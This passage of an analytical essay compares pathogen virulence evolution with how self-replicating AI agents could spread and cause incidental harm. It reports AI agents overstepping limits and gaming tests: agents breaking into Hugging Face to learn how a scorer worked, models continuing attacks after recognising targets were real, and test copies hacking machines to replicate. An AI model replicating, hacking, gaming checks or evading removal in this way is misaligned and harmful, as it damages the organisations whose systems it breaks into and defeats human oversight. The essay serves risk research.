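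The evidence for the hypothesis is still thin. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* describes a meta-analysis which found that pathogens that multiply faster harm their hosts more and transmit better. This supports the core of the hypothesis, but the crucial levelling-off was not statistically significant, and the direct comparison of virulence with transmission rested on only nine studies. Virulence also does not always change in the same direction. Researchers found that HIV had become less virulent in Uganda, more virulent in Italy, the United States and the Netherlands, and was unchanged in Switzerland.

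Bull and Lauring also object that many human viruses spread well but rarely kill. The formula shows why the hypothesis has trouble explaining these viruses. If β is proportional to α raised to some power p between 0 and 1, a pathogen spreads best when it kills a share p of the hosts it infects. The one half above came from using the square root, where p = 0.5. A virus that kills one in a thousand of the people it infects would be at its optimum only if p were 0.001, and then doubling its virulence would raise its transmission by less than 0.1%. Something other than host death is more likely to be holding such a virus back, such as the immune system or a limit on how fast the virus can copy itself.

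Defenders can widen the hypothesis to include other drawbacks of fast replication. Visher and colleagues list several. For example, fast replication may trigger a stronger immune response and thus a quicker recovery, or make people feel so ill that they stay at home. These drawbacks are plausible and support the idea that pathogens face trade-offs, but including them makes the idea less useful for predicting deaths. As Bull and Lauring point out, a trade-off between transmission and recovery alone implies nothing about how deadly a pathogen will become.

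### Hosts whose deaths cost the pathogen nothing

Even where a trade-off exists, it limits the damage only in hosts that pass the pathogen on. People rarely spread rabies or anthrax, so these diseases could become more or less deadly to us with little effect on their R0. The harm such a pathogen does to humans depends on how it evolved in other animals. Visher and colleagues report that viruses from primates tend to be less deadly to people than viruses from more distant relatives, especially bats.

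Hosts of the same species can also differ in how much they affect the evolution of virulence. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* (Barril and Vegué, 2026) models a population in which most hosts recover quickly, while a vulnerable minority stay infected until they die. If the vulnerable hosts are common enough, the pathogen evolves to be mild, because a long infection in one of them gives it more time to spread. If they are rare, selection depends mainly on the hosts who recover and favours spreading fast before the immune system clears the infection, so the vulnerable hosts die at a higher rate.

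Timing matters as well. COVID-19 usually kills after the period in which the patient is infectious, so the death costs the virus little transmission.

A vaccine can remove the disadvantage of virulence if it keeps hosts alive without stopping them from spreading the pathogen. Chickens vaccinated against Marek's disease, a viral infection, can carry and transmit strains that would otherwise kill their hosts too quickly to persist. The virus has become more virulent since vaccination began, and unvaccinated birds now die faster. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* does not predict this effect for vaccines in general.

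### Virulence that evolved for use elsewhere

The bacterium that causes botulism lives in soil. Its toxin can kill people who eat badly canned food, but the toxin is very unlikely to have evolved because it killed them. Levin calls this coincidental evolution, in which a trait evolves for some other reason and happens to harm a particular host. Another likely example is the sticky proteins that help *E. coli* settle in the gut. In the urinary tract, they provoke painful inflammation that may even help the body get rid of the bacteria.

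*Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* (Chapuis, Pagès and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which virulence rose by accident. The researchers grew 80 lines of an insect-killing bacterium in a nutrient broth and moved them to fresh broth every day for 40 days. There were no insects in the broth, so being good at killing them gave the bacteria no advantage. When the researchers then injected the bacteria into moth larvae, the evolved lines were more virulent than their ancestor, although pathogens are usually expected to lose virulence under these conditions.

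It is unclear why the bacteria became more virulent. A general increase in growth rate could explain it, and the evolved lines did start growing sooner in the broth, but the most virulent of them were, if anything, the slowest to start. Evolution outside the host can also reduce virulence by accident, as it did in a different species of bacteria that became less virulent when it evolved defences against predators there.

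### Competition inside one host

A pathogen can go through many generations within a single host, and selection acts on all of them. A mutant that multiplies faster there will take over even if it is worse at reaching the next host. Levin calls this short-sighted evolution.

Bacterial meningitis may be an example. The bacteria normally live in the nose and throat and spread in droplets. Occasionally some get into the fluid around the brain, where they thrive because they have no competitors and face only modest defences. They can't spread from there to another person, and the inflammation they cause can kill the patient. Poliovirus likewise spreads from the gut but paralyses people by invading the nervous system, from which it can't spread to others. When Levin wrote, the evidence was mostly circumstantial. He proposed comparing bacteria from the fluid with the strain that first infected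 the patient, to see whether they had become better at living in the fluid.

Competition between strains can raise virulence without such a dead end. If two unrelated strains infect the same host, a strain that does less harm and keeps the host alive mostly benefits its rival. Lower virulence is more beneficial when the strains are closely related. In mice infected with several strains of malaria, the most virulent strain came to dominate and also transmitted best.

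### Survival outside the host

A pathogen that can survive in soil, water or flour depends less on a living host. Biologists call this idea the "curse of the pharaoh", after Lord Carnarvon, who died after visiting Tutankhamun's tomb. In the first mathematical models, it held only while an epidemic was still changing in size. Later models showed that it holds more widely, for instance when the pathogen spreads only after its host dies, as the beetle parasite does.

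A comparison of 16 human respiratory pathogens fits the idea that pathogens that survive longer outside the body tend to be deadlier. Smallpox and tuberculosis, which are deadly, survive much longer there than cold viruses. But in a comparison of 16 viruses that infect *E. coli*, the more virulent ones broke down sooner. The correlation in humans could also have other causes.

Rafaluk and colleagues point out that the parasite in their experiment outlived the beetles. Its spores would still have been infectious if new beetles had arrived a year later. New hosts probably do arrive in the wild, so exterminating the local population may do the parasite very little harm.

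### The start of an epidemic

While healthy hosts are plentiful, a strain can spread faster than another with a higher R0. On the square-root curve in the table, a strain with α = 1 causes 4 new infections per case each month, and existing infections end at a rate of 2 a month, for a net gain of 2. A strain with α = 4 causes 8, and its infections end at a rate of 5, for a net gain of 3. The deadlier strain grows faster even though its R0 is lower (1.6 against 2).

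This advantage is temporary. Once half of the healthy hosts are gone, both strains cause half as many new infections. The milder strain then holds steady, while the deadlier one shrinks.

Researchers have seen this in two strains of a virus that infects bacteria. One spread mostly by bursting the cells it infected, while the other mostly stayed inside them and was copied when they divided. The first strain dominated early in the epidemic and the second dominated later, as a model had predicted. But if the deadlier strain wipes out a host population early on, that population does not benefit from the milder strain that would have followed.

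### Harm that helps the pathogen spread

Most of the damage described so far is a by-product of replication, but some symptoms may help a pathogen directly. Sneezing spreads cold viruses, and cholera's diarrhoea releases the bacteria into water. Levin finds such explanations reasonable but warns that they need testing, because a symptom can be unpleasant without helping the pathogen.

Some evidence comes from a bacterial disease of North American house finches. Visher and colleagues report that as the birds evolved resistance, the bacterium became more virulent by causing worse symptoms rather than by multiplying faster. If the symptoms help it reach other birds, selection favours the harm directly. Selection also directly favours harm in obligate killers, which cannot spread unless the host dies. For these parasites, the host's death is closer to instrumental than to incidental harm.

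## What a self-replicating AI lives on and how it would spread

A pathogen gets into a host, uses the host's resources to multiply and reaches the next host before the infection ends. A self-replicating AI would go through similar stages on computers. It could copy a model's weights and the software that runs them, or it could copy only the text files that define an agent, while the agent's model keeps running on a company's servers.

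| | Chytrid fungus | AI that copies weights | Agent that copies text files |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it copies | Itself, as zoospores | Weights, software and instructions (about 119 gigabytes in one test) | About 50 kilobytes of text |
| What it consumes | Frog skin | Processors, memory and electricity on machines it rents or breaks into | A little server space, access to a model, and money for both |
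| How a copy starts | A zoospore settles in the skin | A new machine loads the weights and runs them | A new server runs the agent's software and connects to the model |
| How a copy ends | The frog dies or recovers | Someone cleans, disconnects or switches off the machine | The server's owner or the model's provider cuts it off, or the money runs out |

An agent that copies only text relies on outside machinery, as a virus does, while an AI that carries its weights is more like the fungus.

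### Copying text files or copying weights

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model use tools and work on long tasks. In its example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent rents a server through her account, installs OpenClaw, copies its files over and starts a second agent. The copying is harmless because Alice asked for it and can switch both agents off. It becomes worrying if the copy runs somewhere nobody controls, or if Alice stops paying attention.

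The agent's files are probably less than a millionth of the size of a large model's weights, and uploading them takes about a second. Keeping the agent running is harder. Free hosting might be enough at first, but the agent would probably need money eventually. People have already tried to make money with agents through gig jobs, prediction markets and new cryptocurrencies. Many of these attempts fail, but some succeed.

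Such an agent depends on services that other people can cut off. A hosting company can close its server, a model provider can block it, and a payment company can freeze its funds. But someone has to notice the agent first, and to a hosting company it looks much like any other web application that uses a language model. Even if one provider cuts it off, the agent may be able to switch to another.

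An AI that copies its own weights doesn't need a model provider, but it needs much better hardware than one that uses a provider's model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so copying one requires no theft. But the most capable models run on their developers' servers, so a rogue one would have to steal its own weights and then find machines powerful enough to run them.

### When a population grows

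Crawley and Tanaka put these gains and losses into one equation. Suppose that N agents each try independently to add more agents. An attempt succeeds with probability q, each success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears in the time an attempt takes. In each such interval, the population changes by:

N × (κq − μ)

The population of agents grows if κq > μ, so q must exceed μ/κ. If each success adds two agents (κ = 2) and a fifth of the agents disappear in each interval (μ = 0.2), the threshold is q = 0.1.

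With 100 agents and q = 0.15, the population gains 30 agents and loses 20. With q = 0.05, it gains 10 and loses 20. Starting with 1,000 agents multiplies these gains and losses by ten but doesn't change whether the population grows or shrinks.

The equivalent of R0 here is κq/μ. At μ = 0.2, an agent lasts five intervals on average, so with q = 0.15 it adds 1.5 agents over its lifetime.

### How cooperation creates a critical population size

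In Crawley and Tanaka's second model, all the agents work together on one attempt and share what they find. If the attempt succeeds, the population gains κ agents for each existing member. The probability of success now depends on how many agents there are:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N / N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much extra agents help. The formula models an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed share of the cases still failing but multiplies the work, so each additional agent helps less than the one before.

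In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and β is 0.035. Doubling the group to 32 raises the success rate only to about 12%. If the threshold μ/κ is 20%, both groups die out. The success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents, so a population that starts larger than that will grow, even though its individual agents are no more capable.

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The R0 formula for pathogens leaves this effect out, because it treats each infected host as spreading the infection independently. If AI agents behave this way, a safety test on a small group could miss the danger. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

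Nobody knows where the critical size would be for real agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software-security test and got values between 0.025 and 0.069. If the example used those values instead of 0.035, the critical size would range from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. Each fit uses only three data points, from a test that did not involve replication.

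The model's most doubtful assumption is that κ stays constant, as if there were always another machine to take over. A real population would probably use up the easiest targets first, just as a pathogen runs short of healthy hosts. If κ fell from 2 to 1 in the first example, the threshold for q would double to 0.2.

The model also keeps the loss rate μ constant, so each agent is as likely to disappear in a population of ten as in one of ten thousand. But a large population is easier to notice, and defenders who have learned to recognise one copy may be able to remove many. Finally, the model holds the mix of agents fixed, which leaves out evolution among the copies.

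Crawley and Tanaka work out what happens if large groups cooperate less well. If the useful work levels off as the group grows, every population dies out when β is below about 0.026. If agents in large groups interfere with each other, a population grows only between about 760 and 2,610 agents and shrinks above that, so it would settle near 2,610 instead of growing forever.

### How often attempts succeed

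In *AI Replication* (2024), the security researcher Rohlf considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. He argued, among other things, that no existing model was good enough at breaking into other people's systems and that an AI can't study a remote system as closely as the one it is running on.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), separately tests four of the skills an AI would need to replicate itself: obtaining weights, obtaining money or compute, setting up copies, and keeping them running outside human control. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 of 20 groups. This measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least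 once in ten.

In tests designed by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, the models were good at renting computing power, but they all failed an identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving rapidly.

Success rates in AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. It is hard to tell from this figure how models would perform in the real world, because RepliBench simulates many outside services. AISI also does not claim that a model which passes all the separate tests could replicate from start to finish. An agent that succeeded at each of four steps 60% of the time would complete all four 13% of the time, if success at one step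 did not affect the others.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 study by Palisade Research, tested whether an agent could, when told to, break into another machine and install a model there. The researchers gave the target machine a single easy weakness and counted a run as successful if the newly installed model answered requests.

| Model behind the agent | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
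|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is therefore less alarming, because it would leave behind a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time and would be much worse at spreading.

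The copies could sometimes copy themselves again. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time against a second target and 6% against a third, again leaving out refusals. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the run.

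These percentages don't estimate q on the open internet, because the targets had no defences and the agent's instructions included their locations. But the results do show that Rohlf's claim that no model could break in is no longer true.

An agent can also make up for a low success rate by trying again. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines in 15 runs of seven days each. Individual attempts to break into a machine succeeded 44% of the time, but when one copy failed, another could try. The agent reached 20.4 machines per run on average, and in some runs the copies went through seven generations. However, the researchers had written tools to handle much of the installation, because the model made too many mistakes doing it on its own.

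### How many machines it could use

Rohlf also pointed out that language models need specialised graphics processors. This still seriously limits κ. The Palisade study says that few internet servers have suitable processors, and that finding ones an agent could reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck, though the study did not test this step.

However, not every copy needs its own processor. In the design that Guan and colleagues tested, copies on weak machines send their questions to copies on powerful ones. Only five of the 33 machines counted as powerful. For practical reasons, the main experiment supplied the computing power from a shared pool, so the copies never had to set up the model themselves. In a separate test, they set it up in 22 of 32 attempts.

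In the experiment, the number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line at first, then more slowly as the agent ran out of targets and only the machines hardest to infect remained. Crawley and Tanaka's equation for independent agents assumes unlimited resources, so it would have predicted exponential growth. Every machine in the experiment had at least one deliberately planted weakness, so a real network of the same size would probably offer fewer targets.

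In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which looked at much cheaper hardware. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), they ran a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, or about $825 in total. The boxes produced only 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

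In a separate test, a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight devices in a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman had made the devices trivially easy to break into, and they describe the result as an upper limit on real-world success. Models small enough to run on cheap devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. If they kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. A shortage of cheap devices seems unlikely to stop them, since conventional malware called Kimwolf has infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes.

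An AI could also rent machines to run on. The Palisade study puts the price of a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would need to earn about $24 to $48 a day. Rohlf thought legitimate online work could cover the cost of running a model, though probably not of training a new one. Crime could bring in far more money but would attract investigators.

### How quickly people would remove the copies

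Self-replicating programs spread across the internet long before language models existed. Rohlf recalls that early internet worms could reach more than a tenth of all connected computers within hours. Worms became rarer in the 2010s, partly because defenders got better at detecting them and fixing weaknesses, and partly because computers became more varied, so a single attack worked on fewer of them.

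That last protection is weaker against AI. The agent that Guan and colleagues tested spread across Linux, Windows and household devices, choosing a different approach for each target. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to break into machines through weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

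The strongest sceptical argument is that defenders would detect the AI, because the tests mostly left detection out. The network that Guan and colleagues used had no antivirus software or active firewall. Even so, their agent took about five days to reach half of the machines, which would give defenders time to respond. An AI that copies its weights also has to move very large files and run processors hard. Both leave traces, but companies that use AI do the same things legitimately every day, so the traces may not stand out.

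A self-replicating AI could spread even if most of its attempts to copy itself failed, as long as defenders were slow to remove its copies. In the Palisade study, a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and the study cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If an attempt takes an hour and a copy survives for ten days, about 0.4% of copies are lost in the time each attempt takes. With one new copy per success, the population would grow if more than 0.4% of attempts succeeded. Even against the third target, about 1% did, counting refusals as failures. So failed copying alone might not stop an AI that had a steady supply of easy targets, unless defenders noticed it much sooner than an ordinary intruder.

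On cheap devices, replication and removal would be more evenly matched. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to double within days. They use the cleanup of Mirai, malware that hijacked home routers and cameras, as a guide to how fast people could remove it. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers.

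A 92% drop in infections over 14 days is a loss of about 17% a day, if the same share disappears each day. At that rate, a replicator that would otherwise double every four days would shrink slightly. Without the notifications, it would lose only about 9% a day and keep growing. A replicator that doubled every two days would grow even with the quarantine. The calculation assumes that cleaned devices are not reinfected, which they might be if nobody fixed the weakness that let the infection in.

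If a model provider learned to recognise agents that copy only text files, it could cut off all the ones using its models at once. Nobody could do this to copies of an open-weight model running on stolen machines.

### Whether it has happened outside tests

As of November 2026, no self-sustaining population of AI agents was publicly known outside tests. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," Zhou and Freeman wrote in October, as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* Crawley and Tanaka also present their model as a prediction made before anyone has observed such growth.

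The Palisade study considers it easier for people to release a self-replicating AI deliberately than for an AI to escape on its own, because the models and software used in the study are publicly available. Evidence is mixed on whether an AI would start copying itself unprompted. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but the Palisade study cites an experiment in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under pressure and had access to a group of computers. In 2024 the research organisation METR defined rogue agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate type of threat.

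Companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to the Palisade study, Anthropic no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

A self-replicating AI could also start spreading from a test. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had reached real computer systems during security evaluations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In the Hugging Face hack, agents added to their group by recruiting others that were already running, so they didn't need to copy anything.

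## How such an AI could harm people as a by-product

For an AI to hurt people by taking over a computer, somebody has to lose a service that depended on the computer, and then come to harm because the service is missing. (Harm through conversation is an exception, because the AI reaches the person directly.)

Suppose copies of an AI fill the servers where a hospital keeps its records. Doctors can't look up a patient's allergies, and one prescribes a drug the patient can't tolerate. The patient would be fine if the hospital had a spare server, a paper chart by the bed, or a doctor who remembered the allergy. The eelgrass limpet had no substitute for the eelgrass it lived on, and it died out after disease destroyed the eelgrass.

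### Congestion

A program can do serious damage just by making too many copies of itself. On 2 November 1988, a student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread to thousands of the more than 60,000 computers then on the internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) classifies it as a worm, a program that runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other machines. The word comes from the tapeworm, which lives off its host's resources.

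The Morris worm got into computers through flaws in common programs and by guessing passwords. It kept reinfecting machines that already had it, so each ran more and more copies. Some machines became too busy to do anything else, and others failed because they ran out of memory or could not start any more processes. The disruption lasted for days, though Spafford mentions that not everyone considered the worm destructive.

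In January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer overloaded networks as well as machines. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a fix already existed. The worm fitted into a 404-byte message, which each infected machine sent to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in total.

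Slammer contained no instructions to delete or steal anything, but its copies filled network connections. As a result, airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed and the outages interfered with elections. Even people who didn't own a computer could have their flights cancelled. The congestion also slowed the worm's own spread after about three minutes, because its copies were competing with each other for bandwidth.

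Many sites blocked Slammer's messages within an hour. By then it had infected nearly every machine it could, so blocking it freed the networks but saved few computers. Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that hardly any important traffic relied on. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had used the channel for web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did. Blocking an AI could cause the same problem if its traffic looked like that of ordinary customers. In 1988, too, administrators who disconnected their systems to keep the Morris worm out also delayed the instructions for stopping it.

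An AI that copies its weights would probably overload machines before it overloaded networks. At its peak in 2003, the Slammer worm sent about 55 million messages a second, or about 22 gigabytes. In one of the replication tests, a single copy of the AI was about 119 gigabytes, as much as all of Slammer's copies together sent in about five seconds. But the internet carries far more traffic now, so slowing it down would take a great many such transfers at once. A running model can use up a machine's memory and processing power by itself, unless it limits its own use, as some malware does.

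People who share the processors that the AI can use would lose services first. A hospital's old records server could probably host only a copy that relies on a stronger machine, which would take up much less of the server than a copy that runs on its own. The hospital would be more exposed if it relied on an AI service to read its scans, because that service needs the same processors as the rogue AI.

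AI agents have already caused one outage through the volume of their activity. In the summer of 2026, agents in tests at OpenAI were using Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, as a message board. Late on 4 July, they took the service down. They had also hacked it by then, but OpenAI attributes the outage to the volume of activity. The agents had no reason to break a service they were using, so the harm was incidental. It was also minor, since the service was part of OpenAI's own research environment.

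### Damage done while pursuing another goal

The Hugging Face hack began a few days later, when agents in the same series of tests got out onto the internet and attacked the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can break into software. An agent passes a task by retrieving hidden data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents struggling with them started looking for ways to cheat.

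METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how this led to an attack on an outside company. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would give them clues about how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

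As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were worried about. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

Earlier accounts, such as Fortune (2026), say the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR concludes that learning how to trick the scorer mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate answer. METR's account is better supported because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But they had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable.

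Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company for storage and launched their attack from a computer that someone else had rented from the cloud provider Modal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

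The agents broke into Hugging Face on purpose because they thought it would help them pass the test, so the break-in and the theft were instrumental harm. The cost of the clean-up was incidental, because the agents gained nothing from it. According to METR, the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. OpenAI calls their actions a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test, and Fortune reports that an OpenAI employee publicly said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". "Byproduct" is accurate in the sense that OpenAI did not intend the actions and the agents had nothing against Hugging Face.

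The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. In every case the model was looking for a flag in what its instructions said was a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened to each organisation.

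| Who was harmed | What the model did | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A company with the same name as the fictional target | Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data | Instrumental |
| A security company | Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which the company's scanner installed; the model then used the company's credentials to get further in | Incidental at first, instrumental once the model used the credentials |
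| A company that the model found by scanning about 9,000 targets | An internal research model broke into its web application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real | Instrumental |

The security company's case is the closest to that of a pathogen harming a host it did not evolve to infect. Mythos 5 wrote the package for the computers of a made-up company and had no information that the security company existed. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware. The harm to the security company was incidental, although it resulted from a deliberate attempt to break into computers.

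Opus 4.7 is more worrying in another respect. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but still carried on.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million agents doing one such task each would produce about 43 break-ins. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic had told these models to attack something, which most agents are not told to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. These incidents show that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off, but they don't give a rate without the total number of agents.

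None of these agents was a self-sustaining replicator. OpenAI had launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. None of Anthropic's models copied itself out of its test. But parts of the attack outlasted the agents that carried it out. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The keys and code were a little like the spores that the beetle parasite left in old flour, except that they could not grow into new agents.

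If such agents could replicate, more of them would make attempts, and no developer could stop them all by ending a test. They might also break into places where mistakes are more dangerous. METR found that a number of agents seemed to have crashed their own virtual machines while trying out ways to tamper with their records. An agent that experimented in the same way on a water company's computers, perhaps after breaking in to use their processors, could interrupt the supply or let untreated water through, even if it had no information about the people who drank the water.

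### Why an AI without hunger would still use resources

The objection that an AI has no hunger for resources applies equally to Slammer, which filled every connection it could just by copying itself.

A population of agents could also come to seek out more compute, even if none of the agents started out with any desire for it. If some agents are better than others at finding compute, they will stay in the population longer, so after a while most of the remaining agents could be good at finding it.

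This answers only part of the objection. Every copy uses resources, but the number of copies does not have to keep growing. Crawley and Tanaka stress that adding one agent does not establish a self-sustaining population. An AI that copied itself once onto a spare machine and then stopped would use only one extra machine's electricity, too little to matter to anyone.

### Competition for electricity, land and capital

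A large enough population of AI copies could price people out of things they need. Suppose the copies earn money and spend it on renting processors. Data-centre companies see the demand and build more data centres. They buy land that could have been used for housing and borrow money that could have gone to other businesses, and the price of electricity rises. Some households can no longer afford to heat their homes, and an elderly person dies in a cold spell, although neither the copies nor the companies intended any harm.

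The AI would need a great deal of money but no robots, because people would do all the building. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of about 47 gigawatts and about 1.5% of global consumption. If a processor and its cooling draw one kilowatt, the AI would have to rent 47 million processors to use as much electricity as all of those data centres, which would raise global demand by about 1.5%. At the Palisade study's price of $1 to $2 an hour per processor, this would cost about $400 billion to $800 billion a year, even if such heavy demand did not push up the price.

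An AI that stole computing power instead of renting it would use much less electricity, at least if it ran on cheap devices. The Kimwolf malware infected about two million devices. If each drew ten watts, together they would use 20 megawatts, less than a two-thousandth of what data centres use. Many of the devices would have been switched on anyway, so the added electricity use would be lower still.

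A small global increase in electricity demand can still cause a shortage in one region if many of the new data centres are there. But grid operators can refuse to connect them, or supply homes and hospitals first. Competition for electricity could kill many people only if those in charge let it happen or the AI was able to stop them from intervening.

Growth would also be slow by the standards of software. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, a pace that doubles their consumption about every five years. At that pace, data centres would need about six doublings, or about 30 years, to go from using 1.5% of the world's electricity to using all of it. An AI could try to grow faster, but people need years to build a power station, even if the AI can copy a file in minutes. Once the AI had filled the existing machines, its population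 could grow only as fast as somebody built new ones.

### The argument from atoms

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an extreme form of this competition in a 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that an AI would not have to hate people to destroy them. It could be indifferent to them and still use their atoms for something else. Such an AI would consume the body itself, as the chytrid fungus does, so people could die without any service failing first.

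The argument is stronger if it is about the resources people live on rather than the material in their bodies. An AI that kept building over farmland, or diverting rivers to cool its machines, would starve people long before it had any reason to use their atoms. Human bodies would supply little raw material. Eight billion people weighing 50 kilograms each come to 400 million tonnes, about a fifth of the weight of steel the world makes in a year, and an AI would find far more in the ground.

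The AI would need enormous physical capacity to do this against people's will. Today's processors depend on mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations, all of which need human workers. The AI would have to run, repair and build more of these facilities, either without human help or with workers it paid or coerced. It would also have to stop people from cutting the power or destroying the sites. It would not gain any of this capacity by copying itself onto more servers.

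The AI in Yudkowsky's essay is far more intelligent than people. He imagines it designing proteins, ordering them from a laboratory by email and using them to build microscopic machinery, which then builds better machinery. He did not claim that copying alone would make an AI dangerous. Someone who finds his scenario believable has reason to fear indifferent AI because of its ability to control matter, and an AI with that ability could be just as dangerous if there were only one copy of it.

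The argument also assumes that the AI's goals have no natural stopping point. An AI trying to pass a test, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, might not need more resources after passing. A population of self-replicating AIs is less likely to stop expanding, because copies that keep expanding would outnumber those that don't.

### Which of these could kill many people

Congestion has the most direct evidence, because both worms caused it just by copying themselves. But Moore and colleagues mention no deaths among Slammer's effects, and sites began to bring the traffic under control within an hour. To kill many people, congestion would have to disable power, water or hospitals in many places at once, for longer than generators, stored water and paper records could compensate. Slammer had only one way in, so one fix was enough. An AI that found a new way in after each fix could plausibly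 cause a much longer outage, though this has not happened.

The evidence for damage in pursuit of another goal is more recent and comes from actual AI agents. It is less direct evidence about replicators, because developers had launched all the agents involved, and the harm was to companies' data and staff time. Yet this kind of damage could kill people with far fewer machines than congestion would need. One agent inside a power grid's control system could do more harm than thousands of copies that keep servers busy. Much of that harm might be a means to the agent's goal, as it was at Hugging Face, so it fits the comparison with the chytrid fungus less well.

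Ordinary data centres already compete with other users for electricity and land, but on behalf of their owners. To cause many deaths this way, a self-replicating AI would need hundreds of billions of dollars a year or its own industrial base, and governments would have to be unwilling or unable to intervene. The outcome in the argument from atoms is the worst, since everyone could die, but it has no observed precedent and would require abilities far beyond replication.

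A replicator with abilities close to those AI agents have already shown would be most likely to kill people by interrupting an essential service. The number of deaths would depend partly on the AI and partly on how long hospitals, water companies and power grids can manage without their computers.

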